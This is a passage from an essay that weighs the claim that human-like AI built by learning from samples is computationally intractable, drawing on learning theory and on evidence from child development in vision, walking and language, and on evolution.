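Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which van Rooij wrote with Olivia Guest, restates the result without mentioning the criticism. They concede in a footnote that AI systems may predict what people do on well-circumscribed tasks, but not in a domain-general sense. This could answer the ImageNet example, since labelling photographs is a well-circumscribed task. But the definition of AI-by-Learning does not require domain generality. It mentions only samples, a size limit and a small margin over chance, so sorting pictures by brightness fits it as well as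 human behaviour does.

Guerzhoy also compares the argument with a mistake one could make about logic puzzles. SAT is the problem of deciding whether we can make a given formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. It is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. But some formulas are lists of conditions with two parts each, and for these (2-SAT) the problem is easy. For example, if the conditions are "a or b", "not a, or b" and "not b, or c", the first two force b to be true whatever a is, and the last then forces c to be true. A computer can follow such chains through millions of conditions in seconds. So the NP-completeness of SAT doesn't make any particular formula hard, and we have to look at the formula to find out whether it is. By the same reasoning, we would have to look at the human distribution, and Guerzhoy stresses that nobody has proved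 it easy either.

This undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. A lower bound requires an idealized task no harder than the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier in several ways but harder in one, because Ingenia's method has to cope with every distribution, while a real engineer's method only has to cope with those that people produce.

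### Could the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy does not rule out a proof that the human distribution is hard to learn, but describes three barriers to finding one. The first is that the proof would need a mathematical description of that distribution, which nobody has. A proof that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary might make the description unnecessary. Guerzhoy would find such a proof highly interesting, but the 2024 paper does not contain one.

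Another idea is to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow the rules of a hash function, so some of what they do might be as hard to predict as its output. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm, because their working memory is small and they would often need pen and paper. If the samples include what they write down along the way, a learner can see each small step, and the task may become easy. If the samples leave it out, the task may be hard for the uninteresting reason that the learner's data is incomplete. For example, nobody can predict the output of a spy who combines each message with a secret string of random bits (a one-time pad), because the string is missing from the data. Also, when people carry out a complicated algorithm, somebody has probably written it as a computer program, and a learner might find that program among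 its samples.

Idealization (d) makes this repair even harder. A machine passes if it does slightly better than chance over all situations, so it can pass while failing completely on the hard ones. Suppose that in one situation in 1,000 somebody says good morning, and that a behaviour picked at random is almost never appropriate. A program that returns the greeting and otherwise behaves at random then beats chance by about 1/1000. This margin is non-negligible, provided that greetings don't become much rarer as situations become more detailed, and Ingenia could write the program in an afternoon. On the human distribution, then, the formal problem is probably easy for a child and for anyone else. The weak criterion does make the theorem stronger as a statement about all distributions, because even weak success is infeasible on some of them. But anyone who wants to show that human behaviour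 in particular is hard to learn will need a stricter criterion.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias. The "No Free Lunch" theorems of machine learning imply that no learner is better than any other on average over all possible problems, but a learner can do very well on a particular problem if its bias suits that problem. The ImageNet network of 2012 was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns, such as edges, in every part of a picture. This suits photographs because a goldfish looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. Proving the feasibility claim would require showing that nobody could find a bias that suits human behaviour as well as this one suits photographs. Guerzhoy grants that we may never know of a good bias for building a human-like machine, but points out that nobody has proved this.

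If children are learners, their innate endowment is such a bias. Whatever its origin, we should expect it to suit the human distribution, because the people whose behaviour a child has to learn were once children with much the same endowment. A custom or rule of grammar that no child could learn would not be passed on to the next generation.

### How much an endowment can save

A standard calculation in learning theory shows roughly how much difference a bias can make. Suppose a learner considers N possible rules, one of which is exactly right, and receives examples without errors. It must find a rule that is wrong in at most a tenth of new cases, with a 5 per cent risk of failing allowed.

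A rule that is wrong more than a tenth of the time fits a random example with probability below 0.9. It fits m examples with probability below 0.9ᵐ, which is less than e^(−m/10). Since there are at most N bad rules, the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below N·e^(−m/10). To get this down to 0.05, the learner needs

m ≥ 10 (ln N + ln 20).

For N = 2¹⁰⁰, this comes to 10 × (69.3 + 3.0), or about 723 examples.

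So 723 examples contain enough information to choose among some 10³⁰ rules. But the learner still has to find a rule that fits the examples, and for some collections of rules nobody knows a method much better than trying them one by one. At a billion rules per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Blanc and colleagues describe such gaps between having enough data and being able to use it as a recurring phenomenon in computer science, statistics and statistical physics.

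Suppose the learner's endowment excludes all but 2²⁰ of these rules, about a million, and the right rule is among those left. The learner then needs about 169 examples instead of 723, and a thousandth of a second instead of 40 trillion years. The endowment saves some data, but it mostly saves time, which is what Ingenia lacks.

An endowment can also exclude no rules and provide a good way of searching through them. Gaussian elimination does this for linear rules, also called parity rules, which check whether an odd number of selected bits are 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them on 100 bits, so 723 examples are enough here too. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives roughly md² as the number of steps needed to solve m linear equations in d unknowns. For 723 examples and 100 bits, that is about 7 million steps, which take a computer well under a second.

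### Finding a rule and having it stored

Gaussian elimination works only if the examples contain no errors. In the problem of learning parity with noise, as *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) sets it out, there is a secret string s that marks the selected bits. Each sample consists of a random string a and a label

b = a·s ⊕ e.

Here a·s is the correct label under the parity rule. The error e is 1 with probability p below 1/2, and the label flips whenever e is 1.

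Suppose s has 100 bits and one label in ten is wrong. A thousand samples are more than enough to identify the rule in principle, because the right rule agrees with about 90 per cent of the labels, and the chance that even one wrong rule agrees with more than 70 per cent is below 1 in 10,000. But Gaussian elimination treats every label as correct, so if even one of the 100 samples it uses has a wrong label, it gives a wrong rule.

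At this size a learner can still succeed by luck. A batch of 100 labels contains no errors with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A computer can solve one batch after another and test each answer on the other samples, and at about a million steps per batch it should find the rule within minutes. With 1,000 bits, it would need about 6 × 10⁴⁵ batches. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a much faster method, but its running time grows roughly like 2^(n/log n), which still outgrows every polynomial. For 1,000 bits the exponent is about 100, ignoring constant factors, so the method takes something like 10³⁰ steps.

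Noisy parity still seems hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) rests on the assumption that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can reliably recover the secret. Nobody has proved this assumption or derived it from the one about NP that the Ingenia Theorem needs.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* correctly points out that someone can solve a particular instance of a generally intractable problem by exploiting a regularity in it. Its author also suspects that complexity theory is mostly irrelevant to what people and AI systems can do, but noisy parity is a reason to doubt this. If someone picks 1,000 secret bits at random, there is no regularity to exploit, and neither a child nor a data centre will recover them with the methods we know.

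A builder who already knows the rule can easily put it into a machine. A rule on 1,000 bits takes up as much memory as a 125-character sentence, and the machine needs at most 1,000 additions to answer a question. Someone who looked only at the answers couldn't tell whether the machine had found the rule or its builder had put it there.

*The subset parity learning problem*, a post about neural networks, describes the learner's situation as a game. Player A picks a secret selection of bits at random. Player B commits to a network and a way of training it, and only then receives A's samples. The order matters because if B knew the secret beforehand, B could start the network at the right solution. The phrase "for every M, there is some D" expresses the same order, with the method fixed first and the distribution that defeats it chosen afterwards.

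A child is in a position between player B's and the builder's. Its endowment is in place before it meets its family, just as B's method is in place before the samples arrive. But nobody then picks the family's behaviour at random from all possible behaviour, so the endowment may already contain much of what the child needs, as the builder's memory contains the secret. We would have to study children to find out how much it contains, because we can't derive that from a theorem about learning.

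### Which claim needs the developmental reply?

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, draws a bolder conclusion from the existence of human beings. Suppose that producing beings with human language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth have produced such beings, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe that P = NP, and concludes that people who think of humans as purely physical may be begging the question if they assume P ≠ NP in this debate. But this overlooks the possibility, illustrated by the comparison with 2-SAT, that the general problem is intractable and the Earth faced an easy instance of it. In that case our existence didn't require an exponentially unlikely event, and it is no evidence that P = NP.

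The same possibility matters for the challenge from van Rooij and colleagues, who ask anyone who calls human-like AI inevitable to provide a tractable procedure for building it. They add that the theorem makes this impossible. The demand is fair to people who predict certain success, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved success inevitable. But the theorem rules out only a procedure that works on every distribution, while the challenge requires a procedure that works on the human distribution. If children learn, such a procedure exists, but their learning doesn't reveal what it is, since parents can raise a child without knowing how the child learns.

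Neither account of childhood therefore refutes the theorem. Children are not examples of learning from samples if they grow their minds, and if they do learn, their method works on a narrow range of distributions, which the theorem allows. The second account also fits the advice of van Rooij and colleagues to revise an intractable theory as little as possible, because it only narrows what children can learn.

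The feasibility claim is easier to refute, because it concerns the distribution on which children succeed. If they succeed by learning from samples, the claim is false as stated. A defender can deny that children learn this way, which is the developmental reply, or limit the claim to processes that engineers could carry out. A defender who limits the claim has to say what a child has that engineers could not supply.

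## Which parts of the mind grow, and which are fitted to the surroundings?

The developmental reply can protect the feasibility claim only if children do not acquire human cognition from samples of human behaviour. This may be true of some capacities but not others, since a child could grow the ability to see and still have to learn to speak.

One way to test whether an experience shapes a capacity is to take the experience away. If the capacity develops anyway, that experience didn't shape it. If the capacity fails to develop, the experience may have been necessary without determining the result, as food is for adult teeth. Another test is to swap one experience for another. If similar children then develop correspondingly different capacities, as they do with the names of the months, experience helps to determine the result.

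Nobody may do either to a healthy child on purpose, so much of the evidence comes from animals, laboratory tissue, illness and adoption.

### Activity before sight

In many vertebrates, cells in the retina start firing before the animal can see. The activity spreads in waves, which in newborn mice come about once a minute, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*. Neighbouring cells fire almost together as a wave passes, while distant cells fire at different times. If a brain cell strengthens whichever inputs fire together, it will end up with inputs from neighbouring parts of the retina, so the brain can form an orderly map of the retina before the animal has seen anything.

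Experiments on mice show that some parts of vision need the waves and others don't. Neuroscience News' *Eyes Wide Shut* reports that a team at Yale blocked the retinal cells that make the waves flow as if the animal were moving forward, and the mice later responded less well to visual motion. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that mice genetically altered to lack the early waves lost nearly all their retinal selectivity for horizontal motion, whereas the retina's map of preferred directions matured normally in mice without visual experience. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* reports that neither waves nor visual experience affected how the retina organizes its sensitivity to the orientation of lines.

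This supports the no-samples claim for the early stages of vision, since other people's behaviour plays no part in them. It gives less support to the idea that growth excludes learning. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* treats the waves, which the animal itself produces, as material the brain learns from. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) fed simulated waves to a program that looks for slowly changing features, and it developed units much like certain cells in the visual cortex. A brain could do something similar, though the simulation can't show that it does.

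Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, removed this possibility by silencing the whole brain. They kept zebrafish larvae in an anaesthetic that stops nerve cells from firing from a day and a half after fertilization until the sixth day, while the central nervous system forms. They then washed out the drug and showed the fish moving stripes. A larva normally turns in the direction the stripes move, which keeps it from being carried away by a stream. Untreated fish turned the right way about 97 per cent of the time, and fish raised in complete darkness about 95 per cent. The fish with silenced brains did so 75 to 90 per cent of the time, though they can't have learned which way to turn. They swam less than half as often as untreated fish, perhaps partly because their bodies had developed abnormally.

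This is the clearest case of growth without samples, but it concerns one response in a very young fish. For human brains, the closest equivalent is an organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. It has no eyes, ears or body, so any order in its activity cannot come from experience. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on a chip that can record from 1,024 sites at once. The cells fired in bursts that lasted a few hundred milliseconds. In eight organoids, an average of 28 per cent of the cells fired in every burst, in much the same order each time. Mouse brain cells in a flat culture, which lacks the normal structure of brain tissue, showed no such sequences.

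The recorded sequences support the view that human brain tissue organizes its own activity, which is still a long way from a mind. The title of UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world* (2025), goes beyond this evidence. A brain may later use such sequences to store or organize what it experiences, but nobody has shown that the sequences in an organoid represent anything.

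### What two-month-olds see

*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to cognition. The researchers scanned the brains of 130 awake two-month-olds and got usable data from 101. The babies looked at 36 pictures, three each of twelve kinds of thing, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. For every pair of pictures, the researchers compared the patterns of activity they produced in a part of the visual cortex that adults use to recognize objects. Pictures of the same kind of thing tended to produce similar patterns, even after the researchers allowed for colour, size and simple features of shape.

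The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things. The correlation with a perfect separation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 in the 44 babies with usable scans at nine months, and 0.66 in adults. A neighbouring region, which also helps adults recognize objects, showed no sign of categories at two or nine months.

A two-month-old who has been awake for eight hours a day has had almost 500 hours to look around, which is long enough to learn something. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the categories are inborn or learned quickly. They also found that the babies' brains matched an artificial neural network more closely after the network had trained on photographs than before. So a learner can extract such patterns from images, but the babies may have got them in another way.

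Babies born early could help to decide this. The researchers scheduled the scans by due date, so a baby born two months early had about four months of visual experience at its first scan, while a baby born on time had two. If the categories come from experience, the early babies should be ahead, although their time in intensive care may also affect the result. The study included 29 early babies at the younger age, and the researchers plan to make the comparison.

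Whatever the result, if two-month-olds have learned these categories at all, they have learned them from how cats and trees look, not from observing how people behave towards them.

### When there is nothing to see

Vision can still fail to develop if the eyes receive no patterns. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for some months. After they reopened it, hardly any cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kittens behaved as if blind in it. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. Barabási and colleagues point out that in experiments of this kind, inputs that still work can take over the cells that the closed eye would have used, so it is hard to tell whether the damage comes from the lack of activity or from the competition.

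Some babies are born with dense cataracts in both eyes, which let through light but no patterns. In 2001, Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues reported on 14 people born with such cataracts who first saw patterns after treatment, at between two and six months of age. At least nine years later, they were as good as people with normal vision at telling apart faces with different eyes or mouths, but much worse when the faces differed only in the spacing of the features. Those early months without patterns had left a deficit that years of normal seeing did not remove.

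A defender of the developmental reply can accept all this and say that patterned light is like food, which growth needs but which doesn't determine the result. Testing that requires cases where one kind of experience has replaced another. Most people find it easier to recognize faces of the kind they grew up with. In 2005, Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues tested Korean adults whom European families in France had adopted between the ages of three and nine. The adoptees recognized European faces better than Asian ones, just as French people without Korean origins did. So face recognition adjusts to the faces around a child, even after early childhood. However, the samples the child learns from in this case show how people look, not what they do.

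### Legs in water

The best evidence for self-organization comes from the study of movement. A newborn held upright with its feet on a table will often make stepping movements. These usually disappear after two or three months and return around the time the child starts to walk. For a long time researchers attributed this to maturation, believing that the growing cortex suppressed a reflex and later took control of the legs.

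Esther Thelen, whose dynamic systems theory explains development without an inherited plan, noticed that babies who had stopped stepping still kicked when they lay on their backs, with practically the same movement. She suggested that their legs had become too heavy to lift. *Effects of support surface and optic flow on step-like movements* (Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) summarizes three experiments that Thelen's team published in 1984. In the first, babies' weight gain between two and four weeks of age predicted how much their stepping declined. In the second, the team added weights to the legs of four-week-olds, who then stepped less. In the third, they held babies in a tank of water, which made the legs easier to lift, and the babies stepped more.

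Water brought stepping back, which should not have happened if the cortex had simply switched it off. But the legs' weight cannot be the whole explanation either. In 2015, Marianne Barbu-Roth and colleagues found that two-month-olds stepped more when an adult held them in the air than when their feet touched a surface, although their legs were just as heavy in the air. Anderson and colleagues then tested 18 babies between 6 and 13 months old. The nine who could not yet crawl also stepped more in the air, while the nine crawlers stepped equally in both conditions. Most of the non-crawlers stiffened their legs as soon as their feet met the floor, which may have stopped them from stepping. With so few babies, this is only a suggestion. *The Otteroo*, a paper on physical therapy, also points out that no one has directly tested how babies' leg strength relates to their weight.

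Even if Thelen was wrong about the cause, stepping clearly depends on more than a schedule in the brain. *Early Gait Development in Human Infants* (Teulier, Lee and Ulrich, 2015) reports that seven-month-olds, who would not step on a table, step readily when an adult supports them on a small treadmill. Daily practice from birth also keeps the newborn movements going. Babies with Down syndrome, whose hip joints are unusually loose, often get from lying to sitting by sliding their legs apart into the splits, which nobody has shown them and their genes are unlikely to specify. Some inherited circuitry must still be involved, because even babies born without most of the brain make stepping movements (*Human Locomotion in Hypogravity*).

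This is good evidence for the no-target claim. The body, the ground and gravity determine which movements work, so the baby doesn't need a description of walking. It doesn't need to see anyone walk either, since children who are blind from birth also learn to walk, though usually later. *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, by Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, reports that child-care customs can make many motor skills appear months earlier or later, but children everywhere end up walking.

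The no-search claim has less support. Babies' steps vary a great deal from one to the next. Teulier and colleagues, who consider walking a learned skill, regard this variation as exploration, in which a baby tries out patterns and strengthens those that work.

### Children who make a language

Language is a harder case for the developmental reply. The best evidence in the reply's favour comes from Nicaragua, where deaf people had little contact with one another before the 1970s. Then a school in Managua began to bring deaf children together. Its teachers mostly failed to teach them to lip-read and speak Spanish, but the children gestured to each other on the buses and in the school grounds, and a new sign language developed. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) reports that Managua's schools had more than 400 deaf students by 1983. *The organization of verb meaning in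 Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* gives a lower figure of 251 for the main school.

The children who came later learned from those already there, but did they merely copy them? Senghas and Coppola showed a two-minute cartoon to 24 signers and filmed each one retelling the story to another deaf person. Thirteen of the signers had joined the deaf community by 1983, and eleven later. The researchers counted how often the signers moved a sign away from its neutral place in front of the chest, a shift that established sign languages use for grammar. For example, making both "see" and "pay" towards the left can mean that someone saw a man and paid that same man.

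The later arrivals used shifts with this meaning 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for the earlier arrivals, but did not use shifts more often for other purposes (0.40 against 0.48). The difference came from people who had joined by the age of ten, while those who joined as teenagers showed no such progress. The later arrivals had turned the older signers' loose habit into something more like a rule. They also signed faster, although they averaged only 8 years of experience, against 14 for the earlier group.

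The samples were small. Across both groups, only eight people had joined before the age of six and a half, and the difference among them in this use of shifts was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). The comparison also assumes that the way older signers told a story in the 1990s reflects what younger children had seen in the 1980s. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if children only reproduce what they observe.

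It supports the weaker form of the no-target claim, that what a child has to learn adapts partly to the child. The younger children had no finished language to match, and they changed the language as they learned it. But they also took most of what they used from others, including the signs themselves. Senghas and Coppola know of no case of one person producing a complete language alone. Deaf children in hearing families often invent "homesigns" with some consistent order that their mothers' gestures lack, but these systems remain rudimentary.

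The language also did not reach its full form in a single step. Signers in the first three waves of arrivals tended to describe an event with two people in several clauses, with one person in each, such as "woman push, man fall". *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* reports the same tendency in users of American Sign Language who had no accessible language early in life. If grammar simply grew as teeth do, a deaf child among hearing people should have all of it.

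### Simon

A deaf American boy, whom researchers call Simon, saw a complete language, American Sign Language, but only from his parents, who had both learned it after the age of 15 and made mistakes in it. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, tested him at the age of seven on the parts of signs that show how things move. They compared him with his parents and with eight children whose parents had signed from birth. According to Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, the parents used these forms correctly 70 to 75 per cent of the time and Simon almost 90 per cent. On most of the forms, he did as well as the other children.

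Simon could have done better than his parents using only his samples, by preferring the most common form. His parents' errors were inconsistent, so the correct form was usually still the most common one.

Newport describes an experiment in which children did this. Adults and five- to six-year-olds learned a made-up language in which *ka* followed a noun 67 per cent of the time and *po* 33 per cent, with no way to predict which would come. The adults reproduced these proportions almost exactly, but the children said *ka* about 90 per cent of the time.

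A very simple process can have this effect. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, propose a rule that we can picture with L tokens in two piles, one for each form. Whenever the learner hears a form, one token moves to that form's pile from the other, unless the other is already empty. When speaking, the learner picks each form with a probability equal to its share of the tokens. If the source uses the more common form with probability ν, the learner will eventually use it with probability

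P = 1 + (1/L) · [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)], where λ = ν/(1 − ν).

For *ka*, ν is about 2/3, so λ is 2. With ten tokens, P is 0.90, which matches what the children did. This isn't strong evidence that children use this rule, because we can choose L to fit. But it shows that a learner can surpass its source using only samples from that source. Mandelshtam and Komarova say their learner has no additional biases about the patterns in a language, but it does have an inductive bias in the general sense, since the rule pushes it towards consistency. Why children tend towards consistency more than adults do remains an open question, and *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* doubts that children's limited memory is the main reason.

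Simon's case also shows that how much errors hinder learning depends on the type of rule. With noisy parity, wrong labels turn an easy problem into one that nobody knows how to solve quickly, because a single sample gives almost no information about which bits matter. In Simon's case, each correct sample showed the right form directly. Suppose his parents used the right form 70 per cent of the time and one particular wrong form otherwise. After 25 examples, the right form would have about a 98 per cent chance of being in the majority.

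So Simon is evidence against the no-samples claim, although his signing was better than the samples he learned from. He ended up signing like children he had not learned from, but their language reached him only through his parents' imperfect use of it.

### Whichever language surrounds them

The effect of changing a child's experience is clearest in language. A child learns Japanese, Yoruba or American Sign Language depending on who raises them, and this learning starts early.

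Newborns can pick up regularities in speech. In *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, researchers played them streams of artificial syllables while recording their brain activity. The activity followed the repeating patterns, and the babies later responded differently to pairs of syllables that fitted the patterns than to pairs that did not. The same happened when the pattern was in the order of the voices, so this ability is not specific to words.

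By eight months, babies can use such regularities to find words. Speech has few reliable pauses between words, but syllables within a word follow each other more predictably than syllables across a word boundary. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested this in 1996 with four nonsense words of three syllables each, which a synthesizer repeated in random order without pauses. Within a word, the next syllable was always the same, while any of three syllables could follow the end of a word. After two minutes of listening, eight-month-olds could distinguish the words from sequences that spanned a boundary. As Newport remarks, words vary so much between languages that nobody could know them innately.

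The sounds of a language also have to come from outside. Janet Werker and Richard Tees found in 1984 that babies in English-speaking families could hear the difference between two Hindi "t" sounds at six to eight months, but few still could by the end of their first year. Babies who grow up with Hindi keep the ability. In a 2006 study, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested American and Japanese babies on the English sounds "r" and "l", which Japanese does not distinguish. At six to eight months, both groups were right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By ten to twelve months, the Americans had risen to about 74 per cent and the Japanese had fallen to about 60.

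Maturation alone can't explain why the two groups diverged. Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu had already ruled out differences in ancestry or family life in a 2003 experiment. They gave American nine-month-olds twelve sessions of play and reading with Mandarin speakers. Afterwards these babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds better than American babies who had spent the same sessions with English speakers. Other babies who only saw or heard recordings of the same material learned nothing measurable. So the babies needed samples from a person who was responding to them.

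International adoption makes the swap much more complete. In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues studied eight young adults born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. They spoke French like natives, but they could not pick out Korean sentences from sentences in other foreign languages any better than French people who had never learned Korean. Brain scans also showed no special response to Korean. The group was small, though, and the scans could have missed a weak trace of the language.

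Later work did find traces. Jiyoun Choi, Anne Cutler and Mirjam Broersma trained 29 Dutch-speaking adoptees from Korea to tell Korean consonants apart by ear, and recorded their pronunciation before and after. They reported in 2017 that the adoptees' pronunciation improved more than that of Dutch people with the same training but no Korean background. About half of the adoptees had left Korea before they were six months old, and they benefited as much as those who had left later. This strengthens the case against the reply, because these babies had begun to adjust to Korean before they could say a word of it, and then adjusted to Dutch.

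For speech sounds and words, then, children use samples to approach a target set by their community. Contrary to the no-target claim, they are not free to become just anything. A girl in Osaka who settled on her own sounds and words would not be speaking a language anyone understood.

### Capacity by capacity

| Capacity | Do other people set a target? | Does the child use samples of it? |
|---|---|---|
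| Seeing motion and lines | No | No, although some of this growth needs activity or patterned light |
| Sorting objects by sight | Hardly, since it depends mostly on the objects | Perhaps samples of how things look |
| Recognizing faces | Only through how they look | Yes, samples of faces but not of behaviour |
| Stepping and walking | No | It doesn't need to |
| Grammar | Yes, but children can alter it | Yes, and they may go beyond them |
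| Speech sounds and words | Yes | Yes |
| Counting | Yes, for the list of number words | Yes |

The reply works well for the capacities in the upper half of the table, but people share most of these with other animals. The capacities in the lower half do more to make behaviour recognizably human, and all of them depend on samples of what other people do.

The learned part of language is large even if Chomsky is right that most of grammar grows and only a few settings and a vocabulary are left to learn. The vocabulary is by far the larger part. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has learned roughly 12 million bits of information about the language, mainly about what words mean. Their best guess for syntax was about 700 bits. These figures are rough and depend on how one counts, but even a large error in the figure for syntax would hardly change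 the total.

### What a mixed answer does to the reply

A child learning to talk does something much like AI-by-Learning. One situation is someone holding up a cup and asking what it is, and the acceptable behaviours include "cup" in one community and "koppu" in another. After meeting many such pairs of situation and behaviour, the child can respond acceptably in new situations. Children explore and ask for things, and adults adapt to them and teach them, so the samples are not random draws. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, attributes children's speed to this active way of learning, though they are still learning from other people.

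If some parts of the mind grow and others are fitted to the surroundings, the developmental reply cannot exempt the child altogether, as it was meant to. The feasibility claim also covers single capacities such as language, so a counterexample could involve language alone. If children learn a language from samples, however much their innate endowment helps, then such learning is feasible for at least one kind of learner.

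The defender can still plausibly say that the learned part is easy. Suppose a child has to learn 1,000 words, each with 100 candidate meanings. A child who can settle each word separately has at most 100,000 candidates to consider, whereas one who could only test whole vocabularies would have 100¹⁰⁰⁰. Children seem to learn many words more or less one at a time, so learning 12 million bits need not be hard, even though it is a lot of information.

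But a defender who says this accepts premise 4 of the argument from childhood for a large part of human cognition. The defender now claims that children do learn from samples, rather than doing something else, and that they succeed because they start with an endowment that keeps the candidates few and lets a child deal with them separately. An engineer's machine starts with an endowment too, so the defender has to explain how children came by such a good one.

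## Does growth only move the hard problem to evolution?

Evolution took billions of years to produce children's innate endowment. This may explain why a child has so little left to do, but it may also mean that evolution had to solve the hard problem instead. The forum post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes an "inner" algorithm that runs in the human brain and an "outer" one, natural selection, that edits the inner one. If finding the inner algorithm is intractable, we still need to explain how natural selection found it.

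### Following a program and finding one

An embryo's cells divide, move and connect in response to their genes and to signals from neighbouring cells, so the embryo does not have to work out how to make a brain. Finding instructions that lead to a working brain may be far harder than following them.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. An animal should flee in 300 dangerous situations and stay put in a harmless one. It could attend to any of 1,000 cues, such as smells and sounds, but its brain has room for only 100. Each cue is present in exactly three of the dangerous situations and absent from the harmless one. An animal that inherits the right 100 cues can follow the rule "flee if any of them is present", which takes at most 100 checks.

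But the right cues must together cover all 300 dangers, so no two can share a danger. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 cues out of 1,000. Sometimes a suitable set is easy to spot, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one if it exists. Computer scientists call this problem Exact Cover by 3-Sets, and it is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the same distinction when they allow that a human-like program could run fast and prove only that finding one is intractable. So a defender who says that children follow a developmental program has explained why childhood can be short, but must still explain where the program came from.

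### Three theories that leave the work to evolution

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examined whether theories of how people decide what to do move a hard problem to evolution. According to the classical theory, people choose the action with the highest expected utility, given what they believe about the world. No fast method does this in every situation, so the mind's task under this theory is intractable. Three rival theories are meant to make the task easier.

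According to Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's theory of resource-rationality, people make the best use of limited time and computing power. A shopper may join the shortest queue without estimating how long each customer will take, because the estimate would take more time than it saves. But working out which shortcut offers the best trade-off is another optimization problem, and critics say it is harder than the original. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people seldom have to solve it, because evolution has already produced good ways of making most decisions.

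In Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of the adaptive toolbox, people use simple rules instead of optimizing. These rules ignore most of the available information and work well enough in the right surroundings. For example, someone who has to say which of two cities is larger can pick the one they have heard of. This approach works only if people use each rule in situations that suit it, and the theory attributes this ability to evolution.

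Massive modularity is the view, common in evolutionary psychology, that the mind consists entirely of specialized mechanisms. One might detect people who cheat in an exchange, for example. On this view, each mechanism's work is manageable because it uses only a small part of what the person knows, and evolution supplied all of the mechanisms.

Rich and colleagues express evolution's task in all three theories as one formal problem, C-Architecture Adaptation. Its input describes an environment: a set S of situations, a function p that turns each situation s into what the animal perceives, a set of possible actions, and a function m that scores actions in each situation from 0 to 1. The input also specifies a class of permitted architectures. An architecture C is a set of one or more rules for choosing actions, and the task is to find one in the class that satisfies

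(1/|S|) · Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min and cost(C) ≤ d_max,

where the sum runs over all situations in S. In words, the average score must reach a threshold and the cost must stay within a limit. A low threshold represents behaviour that is merely good enough.

The theories differ in the architectures they permit. A toolbox acts as a single fast rule that uses only k of the n bits the animal perceives. A modular mind has several rules that each use only k bits, though together they may use all n. The number of modules can be at most a third of the number of situations, because otherwise the mind could be little more than a table with a separate entry for every few situations. A resource-rational mind also has a single rule, but some rules use more resources than others.

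Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for each of the three theories by reducing Exact Cover by 3-Sets to it. The made-up animal shows how such a reduction can work for a toolbox. Its cues are the bits, k is 100, and the threshold is a perfect score, so a fast method for stocking toolboxes would also solve the puzzle about cues.

The classical theory gives the reverse result. A program that checks every action and its possible consequences, then picks the best, is short and is the same for every environment. It is easy for evolution to find, but an animal that relied on it could starve before reaching a decision. A similar trade-off probably applies to children. A general-purpose learner with few built-in assumptions may need only short instructions, but it leaves the child with a hard learning problem. A richer set of built-in assumptions makes learning easier but is harder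 to find.

### Did evolution face a hard case?

Rich and colleagues argue that a theorem about solving problems can apply to evolution even though evolution has no goal, because they assume only random mutation, reproduction and selection. Complexity theorists widely believe that random choices cannot make an intractable problem tractable, and adding cultural evolution doesn't change this.

That answers the objection about blindness, but the theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no fast process finds a good architecture in every possible environment, but evolution only had to work in the environments on Earth. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia Theorem, that nobody has shown the human distribution to be a hard case, also applies here.

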